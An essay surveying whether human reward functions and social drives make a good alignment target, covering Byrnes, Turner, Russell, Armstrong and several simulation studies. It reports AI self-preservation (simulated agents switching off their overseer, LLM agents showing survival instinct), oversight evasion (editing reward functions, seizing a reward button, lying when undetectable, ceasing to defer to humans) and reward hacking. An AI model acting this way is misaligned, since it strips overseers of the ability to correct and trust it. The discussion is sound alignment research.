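Butlin proposes, as a general test, that a set of someone's values is a good target for alignment only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. This test concerns what a machine should promote in people's lives, which is a different question from which drives it should have, since a person with admirable drives can have a miserable life. But if human rewards are a poor guide to what is good for people, an engineer can't assume that a machine trained on those rewards will learn it.

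Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Hedonists say it is pleasure, some say it is getting what one desires, and others list goods that are worth having whether or not one wants them. Butlin uses such a list as a rough check. It includes pleasure and happiness, friendship and virtue, and perfectionist goods such as knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities.

Human rewards do fairly well on this check. If people can get a lot of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships, Butlin argues, a high-reward life would include those, along with plenty of food and little physical suffering. The perfectionist goods are the likeliest to be missing. However, psychologists have found that people explore, play and learn for their own sake, and some researchers explain this by supposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. In its simplest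 form, the reward would be

r = error before − error after

where the error is how badly the learner predicts something. A child whose error on a puzzle falls from 40 percent to 30 gets a reward of 10. A puzzle the child has already mastered gives nothing, and neither does one that is hopelessly difficult. Someone with a lot of this reward would have to keep learning new things.

Two parts of this hopeful picture are doubtful. Plenty of food, such as sugar, is good for people only up to a point. Social rewards may not require real relationships, because the inborn detectors behind them are crude. Soft touch calms a lonely mouse, and a gosling can become attached to a boot. A person might likewise get much of the reward of friendship from something that is not a friend.

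Butlin's larger worry comes from the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give you any experiences you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. Many philosophers judge that a life in the machine would not be good, though a consistent hedonist would disagree. Butlin concludes that we should be wary of any target on which such a life would score highly.

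How human rewards would score life in the experience machine depends on how pleasure relates to reward, which is uncertain. If pleasure is the reward, a very pleasant life in the machine scores as highly as an equally pleasant life outside it. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, the machine might produce pleasure without the reward it normally signals. If pleasure is one of several kinds of reward, life in the machine could still lack the others.

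Berridge's work complicates the related worry about brain stimulation, because he suspects that electrodes once thought to cause intense pleasure caused wanting without much liking. Rats and psychiatric patients worked eagerly to switch on these electrodes in their brains, which researchers took as a sign of pleasure. But the same electrodes made rats suddenly start eating, drinking or mating, and gave patients sudden sexual urges or other strong motivations. In a more recent case, a man whose electrode had just been switched on said that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to visit it, which he did the next day. A life of constant stimulation could therefore score very highly on a dopamine-based measure without being pleasant, which makes such a measure a worse target than pleasure.

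de Font-Reaulx offers a way out. On his view, reward signals inform the brain about value but do not constitute it, so an electrode gives a person false evidence, much as a heater under a thermometer doesn't warm the room. This would explain why a machine that cared about people should not simply stimulate their brains. But he defines basic value by its role in motivating a person, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes the brain's estimates of it accurate. If nothing does, it is hard to say what the electrode's evidence is false about.

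### Evolutionary debunking

Philosophers have a more general argument for distrusting what evolution gave us. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce it with a story about a pill, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

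1. Natural selection significantly shaped some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection does not track which values are right. It favours whatever helps genes to spread.
3. So the values it shaped are unjustified, unless we have some independent reason to hold them.

The conclusion is only that these values lack support, not that they are wrong. The decision to copy a reward function rests on the belief that the function leads to good values, and the argument applies to that belief. The reward function itself is not a belief, so it can't be unjustified in this sense.

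Premise 1 is more plausible for inborn rewards than for the values people build on them, because culture shapes those values more. The transfer proposal would copy the inborn rewards, the part of human motivation most vulnerable to the argument.

Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which concern particular values, from global ones, which concern all values in some domain, such as morality. Philosophers have made local arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution and favouring our own species. One ambitious global argument concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken and beyond correction. If that were right, we couldn't choose a better target for a machine, because we would have to rely on those same mistaken values to choose it.

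Dale and Saad do not endorse the ambitious version, and describe the standing of debunking arguments in general as "extremely controversial". One objection is that the same reasoning might undermine too many of our other beliefs. Another is that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn most of what we believe than to accept it. The philosopher Sharon Street responds differently, holding that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, so there is no worry that evolution misled us about them. Dale and Saad reply that this view of morality may itself be open to debunking, and that even if it is true, careful reflection on where a value came from could lead us to give up that value.

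The local arguments are more useful to an engineer, but they also apply to drives one would like to keep. Selection clearly favoured parents who loved their children, so premise 1 applies to parental love at least as well as to the desire for revenge. Dale and Saad warn of a similar danger for machines, that a system that learned to discard human favouritism towards our own species might go on to discard the importance of friends and family. They recommend that machines err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, since a mistaken change could make a safe machine dangerous.

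A debunking argument therefore shows that the fact that humans evolved to have compassion is not a good enough reason to copy it. Defenders of compassion have to say what is good about it, but the argument can't show that it is a bad thing to copy.

### Spite and status

That is hard to do for some drives. Spite is a willingness to pay a cost in order to harm someone else. Let x be how well things go for an agent and y how well they go for another person, and let the agent's reward be

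r = x + ay

The agent cares about the other person if a is positive and is spiteful if a is negative. Suppose it can choose between an outcome worth 5 to each of them and one worth 4 to itself and 0 to the other. With a at 0.5, the rewards are 7.5 and 4, so the agent chooses the first outcome. With a at −0.5, they are 2.5 and 4, so it gives up a point to leave the other person with nothing.

A craving to be ahead of others resembles the case where a is −1, because the reward is then x − y. An agent can increase that difference by doing better or by making others do worse, and the latter might be easier for a very powerful machine. Status-seeking in people is usually less harmful, since they also win admiration by curing diseases or writing good songs. *Too Materialistic to Get Married and Have Children?* (2015) suggests that the drive was manageable in an ancestral village of 100 to 150 people,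 and that modern materialism may be a harmful form of it. A machine with the same drive could compare itself with everyone on earth.

### Leaving the faults out

Defenders of the transfer proposal can reply that engineers can choose which parts of the reward function to copy, whereas evolution had to work with whatever mutations arose. Byrnes would leave out several of its drives. In the formula, an engineer could keep the concern for others and make sure that a is never negative. The engineer could also drop the taste for sugar, since a robot has no use for it.

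This reply defeats the simplest version of the objection, but it assumes that the faults can be separated from the rewards worth keeping. The wish for approval, which Byrnes would keep, may share much of its machinery with the craving for status. One circuit might produce both sympathy for a friend and pleasure at an enemy's suffering, depending on how the brain classifies the person. On Byrnes's account, social rewards also depend on learned thoughts, so those rewards could change with who counts as a friend, and an engineer could not prevent that just by editing the inborn rule.

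Defenders can also point out that the critics' own standards come at least partly from inborn drives. Someone who calls the taste for sugar a fault cares about health, and someone who condemns spite probably feels some sympathy for its victims. If the human reward function were as bad as its harshest critics suggest, we would have no reason to trust the judgment that it is bad.

That is a good reply to anyone who rejects all human values, but it is a reason to copy more than just the rewards. People who criticise their own drives use what they have learned about health, other people and the future, and they get help from doctors and friends. Someone who loves biscuits can decide to keep them out of the house, but a machine with only the inborn liking for sweetness would have no reason to do so.

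## What happens when human drives are built into a machine

The fifth premise is that a machine trained on the human reward function would acquire the values that the function gives people. Even if engineers found the right drives and removed the faulty ones, they would still have only a rule for assigning numerical rewards. The machine's values would depend on how it learned from those rewards.

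### From rewards to values

As the addictive drug example showed, people do not simply pursue their own reward. Some even take medicine to change what they find rewarding. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. They are in effect editing their reward function to match their learned values. Most of us approve of this in people, but if a machine edited its own reward function this way, its engineers would lose their main means of controlling its goals.

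An agent can also protect its values by avoiding experiences that would change them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, so his reward function has never trained him to want them. The same foresight could help a machine that had learned to care about people keep caring about them. It could also help a machine with worse values escape correction, so what the machine learns early matters a lot.

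A machine's early life would differ from a child's in its body, its culture and its speed of thought. Speed alone could greatly change what it learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child's brain takes ten learning steps a second and discounts a future reward by a factor of 0.99 for each step of delay. A smile that arrives two seconds after a kind remark is 20 steps away, so it counts for 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent of its full value. For a machine with the same reward function and discount factor that thinks a hundred times faster, the smile is 2,000 steps away and counts for 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths of its full value. The machine would hardly learn to be kind for the sake of smiles. An engineer could correct this by changing the discount factor, but would first have to notice the problem.

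Turner accepts that rewards and values differ, and finds this encouraging. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he argues that the way a person's reward circuitry produces their values is a much better guide to AI than evolution is. Pessimists about AI often cite evolution because it selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Like machine training, the process within one person makes many small adjustments to a single learner, and it has happened billions of times. Turner compares an engineer to a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer chooses the treat for its effect on the dog, even though lifted paws aren't the goal, and Turner thinks engineers should choose rewards in the same way.

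Turner also thinks that a machine that learned good values would tend to keep them. A machine that came to value bananas early in its training would try to steer the rest of the training so that it kept valuing them. But if it had come to value fruit in general, it would protect that value instead, and its designers might not notice the difference until it had produced apples on a huge scale. Turner grants that his argument is not conclusive.

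Pope's theory offers a further reason for hope. He thinks a person's values result from bargaining between many fairly simple learned circuits with different goals. A rough copy of the human drives might then be good enough, since strengthening or weakening one circuit would change the bargain without ruining it. Turner illustrates this by imagining a second version of you whose brain had swapped the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals. The two of you would mostly get along, and could agree to fill one part of the galaxy with rabbits and another with spiders.

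That seems right about spiders, but both versions of you care about other people and are willing to bargain. An error in the drive that produces this willingness would be much more serious. Small differences can also grow, because people with slightly different values build different surroundings and then learn different things from them. Since Pope and Turner do not claim that every detail of human development matters, they need a theory that tells engineers which details do, and nobody has confirmed one yet.

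### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has worked out in more detail than most what an engineer might install. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he concentrates on four social rewards, which depend on whether the agent regards someone as a friend or an enemy and on what that person is thinking about:

| | The person is thinking about something else | The person is thinking about the agent |
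|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: the friend's pleasure feels good | Approval reward: the friend's good opinion feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation reward: the enemy's annoyance feels good |

A simplified formula covers all four:

r = f × h

Here h is how good or bad the agent believes the other person feels, and f is the agent's attitude to that person, positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The reward depends on a belief, so it can arrive through thought alone. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who is confused by a remark and feels pleased an hour later, on realising it was a compliment.

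Sympathy reward by itself would produce a machine that tries to give people as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes expects a very powerful machine of this kind to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, or to replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. People's requests to stop would matter to the machine only to the extent that preventing them took effort.

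Approval reward makes people want their friends to like and admire them, and leads them to follow norms and respect what others want. A machine with only this reward might behave well to win approval, but it might also brainwash people into adoring it. Pride could prevent that. Byrnes explains pride as approval that people give themselves by imagining how they look to others, and he would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day. Someone proud of being honest has a reason not to lie even when nobody will find out.

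Byrnes hopes that the two rewards would restrain each other. Sympathy would give the machine a reason to care how people's lives go, and pride in respecting people would stop it from forcing pleasure on them. But he finds the effects of approval reward hard to predict, and those of the combination even harder.

Byrnes would leave out the two hostile rewards, most simply by making f always positive. A machine without spite could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. He also suspects that partly separate groups of brain cells handle friends and enemies, which would make the hostile rewards easier to remove. However, he thinks people understand each other's feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person. He considers allowing a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding some other way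 for the machine to understand it.

### Building the rewards in

For any of this to work, the machine needs concepts of human feelings that the reward function can recognise. One way is to give the machine similar feelings and let it learn the concepts from its own experience, as people do. Another is to let it watch a lot of video, then search its network for the concepts it has formed and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method. He thinks writing the concepts by hand would fail, because the hard part is specifying how a feeling relates to everything else in the world. All these methods would benefit from a detailed account of human emotions, which does not exist.

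The machine also has to use these concepts by paying attention to people and thinking about how they feel. Byrnes would reward it for doing so. He would also use ordinary machine learning to build detectors for faces and speech, like the ones he believes are in the human brainstem.

Finally, thoughts about people's feelings have to trigger the rewards. Video could be enough for sympathy, but approval requires people who react to the machine. Byrnes imagines conversations in which someone gives the machine a problem and says "great!" when it finds the answer. The programmers could choose whose approval rewards the machine, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

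A machine that wants the right person's approval may still want it for the wrong things. Suppose it wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh praises the machine only when it makes a good impression on him, sometimes through honest work and sometimes through work that merely looks honest. The machine is therefore likely to learn to make good impressions.

Byrnes prefers to start from something the machine enjoys for its own sake. He compares two wine lovers, one who took up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs and another who loves the taste. The second man tends to admire people who share his enthusiasm, imagines their approval, and so becomes proud of knowing about wine. In the same way, a machine that hated being confused might become proud of understanding things and explaining them honestly. Byrnes believes this happened to him. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable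 nerd" that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds.

He calls this plan his favourite but expects it to fail. He is still unsure how enjoyment turns into pride, and says that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a roundabout method. That criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to study people, because the method might be a special case of something simpler that nobody yet understands.

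### Whom the machine counts

Our inborn detectors for people work well on family members and ignore bacteria, but many other cases are unclear. Some people, for example, care about the feelings of flies. A machine that applied such detectors too narrowly might be as indifferent to humans as we are to bacteria, and one that applied them too broadly might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

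Better detectors would not fully solve this, because sympathy can give an agent a reason to stop caring about someone. If a stranger's suffering brings a reward of −5, the agent can get rid of the pain either by helping or by ceasing to think of the stranger as someone who matters. Byrnes thinks people often make this choice without noticing, according to which option feels better. The desire for approval can instead lead people to care about more beings, as when someone starts to care about bees because their friends do. Which beings a machine cared about might therefore depend on whom it admired.

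### Good behaviour without equal power

If people behave well partly because they might get caught, a very powerful machine with the same drives might not behave well. Suppose a lie gains an agent 5 units of reward but loses it 100 if someone finds out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the lie's expected value is 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent tells the truth. With a 1 percent chance, it is 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent lies. A machine far more intelligent than anyone around it could make the chance of discovery even smaller.

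Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. His main objection to such functions is that they can't distinguish an undetected lie from the truth. He thinks human social rewards avoid this problem because they also depend on what a person is thinking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a supernatural being that offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

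In Byrnes's debate with himself, the pessimist doubts that pride would survive great power. People often start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, so real people may occasionally need to reinforce the influence of an imagined audience. The optimist replies that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. He adds that if people do need real contact to keep behaving well, perhaps that need depends on some setting in the brain that engineers could change in a machine.

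Byrnes also looks at his own motives. The prospect of being caught in a lie bothers him even when the other person would not much mind, but he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride matters more to him than punishment. This is only one man's introspection, and he has never had the power he is worried about. He thinks virtue can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

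His pessimist also worries that sympathy would slowly weaken pride. A machine that wanted both to put everyone in bliss and to follow social norms might gradually change the norms until nobody objected to the heroin. The optimist answers that human cultures drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas a machine with foresight would see where it was heading and could disapprove. He adds that since very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would have no effect, some strength in between should influence the machine without taking over. That is plausible, but it does not show that a machine with this strength of sympathy would behave well, and nobody knows what the strength is.

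### Whether to keep updating

Byrnes's hardest problem is how long the machine should keep learning what is good and bad from its rewards. Suppose it has learned to recognise happiness partly from smiles. If it keeps updating and somebody invents a drug that makes people smile, it will learn that the drug is good. If it stops updating, it may fail to recognise happiness when people start talking to it through animated characters, because what it learned about faces no longer applies. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable.

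The human brain may partly avoid the dilemma by updating selectively. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that the circuit that recognises other people learns only while someone is present, when inborn detectors respond to a face, a voice or a touch. At other times it keeps working but does not learn. This would explain why people don't gradually unlearn compassion for those who are out of sight. Selective updating would not stop a machine from learning the wrong lesson from someone who was present and smiling because they had been drugged.

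A similar dilemma applies to values in general. If programmers lock in the belief that torture is bad, they prevent some moral progress and may build a machine that fails when the world changes. If they don't, they can't be sure what the machine will value later. Byrnes leans towards continuing to update in both cases, mainly because human societies already live that way. He adds that the machine could use its foresight to protect the values it cares about most. A machine that only gave advice would face fewer upheavals at first, but it could still change its mind about basic questions by thinking about philosophy.

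### Byrnes against LeCun, Silver and Sutton

Byrnes is much more critical of researchers who think the problem is nearly solved. He wrote one critique in reply to LeCun and another in reply to David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but he criticizes all three researchers for assuming they already know, in outline, how to make powerful AI care about people.

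LeCun can answer that his guardrails, unlike a reward, would constrain the machine regardless of what it had learned. But a machine could satisfy a badly written guardrail for empathy without making anyone feel better.

In their chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on measurements of the world. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. A neural network would determine the combination, and the user's reports of satisfaction would adjust it over time. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

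Byrnes replies that a capable machine could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise forever, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Silver had already addressed a similar worry on a podcast. He said that a machine that began covering the world with paperclips would detect people's distress and change its reward, though he stressed that the idea needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that the machine could also force people to look happy. He compares choosing among a hundred such signals to choosing a spot in a 100-dimensional snake pit, because adjusting the combination does not help if every available combination leads somewhere bad.

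These examples depend on the machine coming to want whatever raises its reward. Turner would question that, since he thinks rewards shape an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Byrnes agrees that an agent's goals can differ from its rewards, but argues that continued learning keeps pulling its values towards the reward function, including any mistakes in that function. If he is right, a careless reward function is dangerous. It might do less harm if Turner is right, but engineers would also find it harder to predict what a careful one would produce.

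In another defence of Silver and Sutton, a commenter argued that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build anything powerful, because machines that get reward by cheating do not learn to do useful work. Byrnes replied that people could hold a reward button and press it only when they were sure that the work was good. A machine trained this way might earn its owner a billion dollars, but it would do so only to get the button pressed, and it would take control of the button once it could. Byrnes's reply seems to me the stronger argument, at least for tasks whose results people can check, because it doesn't depend on progress in making machines care.

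Sutton asked in a talk why people already fear machines that do not exist. Byrnes points out that the chapter itself confidently predicts what such machines will be able to do. If people can work out these abilities from the algorithms, they can also try to work out the machines' motivations.

### Learning from a caregiver who leaves

Nobody has built Byrnes's design, which requires a kind of AI that does not exist yet. Researchers have instead tested parts of the idea on small simulated agents, using rewards they wrote themselves. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) asked in *Value Internalization* whether an agent could keep the values learned from a caregiver's approval after the caregiver had gone.

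The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. A four-step route therefore had a total reward of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, ignoring discounting. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the total for the same route fell to −0.18. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square.

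Other agents trained a second network to predict the caregiver's rewards. Their total reward was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the second network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. These agents carried on as if the caregiver had never left. Agents that had trained with one obstacle could also use their predictions to learn to cope with five, and did about as well as agents that still received the real rewards. Each result is an average over ten runs.

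Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tried a task in which the agent had to help someone else. A boulder blocked a second player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached the goal. Agents with the second network kept moving boulders after the caregiver left.

But the second network had to be accurate. When the experimenters trained it on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agents began to walk in loops. Their internal reward rose while they reached the goal less often. This is reward hacking, and one would also expect it from an agent that stops updating its idea of what is good before that idea is accurate.

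The experiment gives some evidence that approval can leave a lasting motive, which is part of what Byrnes needs pride to do. However, the experimenters assumed that the agent already valued the caregiver's approval. The caregiver also never made a mistake, and the agent had no way to deceive it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had praised the agent for moving the boulder, as a parent might, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders.

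### Agents that get hungry

Other researchers start from bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin, for example, theorize that reward is the relief of a deficit. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes simulated agents that go straight to food when their energy is low and explore more freely when it is not. It argues that such needs can become the basis of care if an agent's needs come to include another's.

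Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with a task based on monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. At each step, a well-fed agent had a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry. A round ended early if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps. The agent with the food tried to keep down the total drive

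D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

Yoshida and Man set each agent's drive at about 0.05 when it was well fed and 3.0 when it was hungry. Feeding a hungry partner did not change the agent's drive when w, the weight on the partner's drive, was 0. When w was 0.5, feeding the partner reduced the agent's drive by about 1.5, half as much as relieving its own hunger.

In 20 runs of each version, agents with w at 0 hardly ever shared food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Agents with w at 0.5 learned to share and kept both alive. Those that could not see their partner's state passed food too often as a precaution, while those that could see it matched their help more closely to its needs. Yoshida and Man got similar results when the agents had to carry the food across a grid or find each other in an open field.

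In a further test on the grid, the agent had to infer how its partner felt from an outward expression. It learned to do this from how its own expressions matched its own hunger, much like the first of Byrnes's methods for giving a machine concepts of feeling. Pairs survived for about 350 steps on average when the agent could read its partner's need but did not share it, and for as many as 2,800 when it could read the need and also shared it.

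The agents predictably helped when the experimenters rewarded them for it. The more useful finding is that understanding another's need was not enough to make them help, which supports Byrnes's view that a machine could read people perfectly and still not care about them. However, both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, so one could learn about the other by studying itself, which a machine with no stomach could not do to learn about human hunger. The agents also could not make a partner look well fed without feeding it, so the experiment did not test the kind of cheating that worries Byrnes most.

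Some machines also behave as if they had drives that nobody gave them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a simulated world and found that they developed ways to survive without being told to, and that larger models were more aggressive. The models may have a real goal of surviving, or they may just be imitating the people in their training text. Either way, engineers who added human drives to a language model would be adding them to a system that already behaves as if it had some.

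### Care as a reward or as a veto

The newest experiment adapts Hinton's maternal proposal by making the machine the child. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) trained small networks in a world where people sometimes ask for water. The child can bring it, for a reward of 3, or continue its own task. A "mother" network steps in when the child is about to do harm and later leaves.

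Balogh first proves that a learner whose rewards and inputs do not depend on what happens to people will learn the same behaviour regardless of what counts as harming people. The simulation results matched this to the last digit. Like Yoshida and Man's selfish agents, the child could tell that people were thirsty but had no reason to help.

Adding care as one more reward did not reliably solve the problem. If the child loses c in reward for neglecting a thirsty person, neglect still earns it more overall once its own task is worth more than 3 + c. A penalty of 100, for example, fails once the task is worth more than 103. If the child's other rewards always lie between −M and M, a penalty does work, but it has to be greater than 2M. Engineers could limit rewards in this way, but Byrnes could not simply make sympathy that strong, because he needs other motives to restrain it.

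Balogh's solution is a veto by a separate network, which scores how acceptable each action is for the people it affects. The child can choose only among actions that score at least a half. If none does, it must take the best available. In the tests, networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even when the child's rewards grew. The veto is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a maternal instinct, because it limits what the child can do without requiring a drive to help.

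The score still depended on what information Balogh gave the network. Children that had learned to help Anna and Béla by name failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases, a small example of the problem of which people a machine takes into account. Balogh avoided this by describing people only by their situation, such as whether they were waiting for water and how long they had left. A network trained with two people then worked for 128 without further training. But this required a list of 27 roles, which was complete only because so little can happen in that world compared with the real one.

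The veto also did not cover the mother herself. In one version, the child could switch her off to stop her from interrupting its rewards. Balogh calculates that this becomes worthwhile when the reward for helping is less than about 82 percent of the reward for the child's own task. If the reward for helping is 3, the task reward must therefore be above about 3.7. When Balogh set the task reward at 6, the children in all five runs frequently switched their mother off.

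## What value learning can aim at instead

The children in Balogh's simulation switched off their mother because they had a fixed reward to pursue and she kept interrupting. Value learning can try to avoid this by having a machine learn about people and act on what it learns, instead of giving it a copy of their drives. Researchers have proposed several things that it could learn:

| Target | What the machine learns | Main evidence |
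|---|---|---|
| Uncertain preferences | Which life each person would prefer, and how unsure it should be | What people do, including their answers to questions |
| Synthesised preferences | One utility function that combines a person's conflicting preferences | The mental models people use when they compare options |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more and thought longer | Detailed models of people's minds |
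| Evolved values | Which outcomes humans evolved to prefer | Evolutionary psychology |
| Role norms | How a good assistant or a good driver behaves | People's judgments of conduct in that role |

None of these targets requires humans to have a single inborn reward function, although evolved values depend on some inborn dispositions. Designers would also avoid deliberately copying spite or the craving for status into the machine. But someone still has to find out what people want, and the machine still has to act on it.

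### Machines that stay uncertain

Russell sets out three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Neth (2025) explains this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

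- If Rob books without asking, the average result is 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the result is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice would like the hotel and says yes, and its average value is then 30. Otherwise she says no and the result is 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking Alice is better than booking the trip outright because she will refuse if it is a trip she would regret. An off switch works the same way. If Alice switches Rob off only when it is about to do something bad for her, Rob has no reason to disable the switch, because its goal is to do what is good for her. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) proves a general version of this result, which holds if the human is "not too irrational".

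That condition becomes harder to meet as the machine grows more confident. Suppose Rob now believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking brings 40 on average, and asking brings only slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might also mishear the answer. If Rob hears one answer in twenty as its opposite, asking brings only about 38.5, so Rob will book without asking. Asking loses its advantage once Rob gets about one answer in eighty wrong. In the first example, Rob could get almost a third of the answers wrong and still do better by asking.

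Alice can cause such errors herself. The wording of a question changes people's answers so much in experiments that more than one in eighty of her answers would probably be misleading. A machine like Rob might therefore defer readily while it had little information about people, and stop deferring once it had high confidence in its model of them.

Neth also doubts that every machine would choose to learn. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by getting free information before it decides. The proof assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation, so a real machine would only approximate it and might know this. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also choose not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Neth grants that nothing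 in the design of current AI obviously corresponds to such decision rules. These objections to a proof about idealised agents show that deference is not guaranteed, but they don't show that it is unlikely.

In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that people often ask Russell whose values he would put into the machine. Russell replies that putting in values is the mistake to avoid, because they are so hard to get right. He would instead have the machine learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He considers this feasible because Facebook already keeps more than two billion individual profiles. However, a profile that predicts which advertisement someone will click on is very different from one that predicts which life they would prefer.

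Russell's proposal is still subject to the theorem that behaviour fits almost any reward function unless the observer knows how people plan. The theorem covers Alice's answers because they are behaviour too. If Rob considers it possible that she always says the opposite of what she wants, asking her more often won't help. Rob's designers have to give it an assumption, such as that "no" usually means no. Rob's uncertainty about what Alice wants makes a wrong assumption less dangerous, as long as Rob is also uncertain about the assumption.

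Russell lists further problems in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019). Human preferences can be inconsistent, they adapt to circumstances, and some of them are nasty. He would give no weight to nasty preferences such as sadism and envy. That seems right, but a machine could not learn this rule just by satisfying a sadist's preferences. Its designers would have to supply the rule or derive it from what other people want.

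### Combining conflicting preferences

Armstrong, who helped to prove the theorem, would look for preferences inside the mind. He starts from what he calls partial preferences. These occur in a person's mental model of a situation and compare two versions of it that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich" or "this is much worse if there are witnesses around". Armstrong then wants to combine a person's partial preferences into a single utility function,

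U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

where each u is a partial preference, extended to cover all situations, and each w is its weight. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes the procedure as working from the top down, so that preferences about preferences can change how the machine combines the rest.

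This lets a machine assess whether the man who regrets his second slice of cake should eat it. Suppose his liking for the taste has a weight of 3 and his dislike of stomach aches a weight of 2. Eating the slice then scores 3 − 2 = 1, so he should have it. But if he also wishes he cared less about sweets, and this wish halves the first weight, the slice scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and he should leave it. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine also needs information about what he thinks of his own appetite.

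Armstrong accepts that treating these mental models as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption. He thinks contradictions between preferences are less of a problem than they seem, because a compromise usually exists. For example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

Armstrong would find many of the partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation can create new preferences. Even a short question may do so. A commenter on the proposal said that he had no preference between tea and coffee until asked, and that he would then imagine a particular cup of each, depending on how the question was framed. Armstrong replied that the commenter's tastes and general liking for pleasure would still help settle the matter. That is a fair answer for drinks, but it is weaker for questions about which people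 have no relevant experience. Another commenter values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so a machine could not learn how to tell by averaging over this person's existing preferences.

Armstrong wants a single utility function because he expects it to remain stable when a machine modifies itself. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that this approach could lead to safe AI, and a 95 percent chance that some of the ideas would help other methods.

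### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the safety of superintelligent machines, proposes that a machine act on what people would want under better conditions, such as if they "knew more" and "thought faster". He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this would not simply hand him box A, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition.

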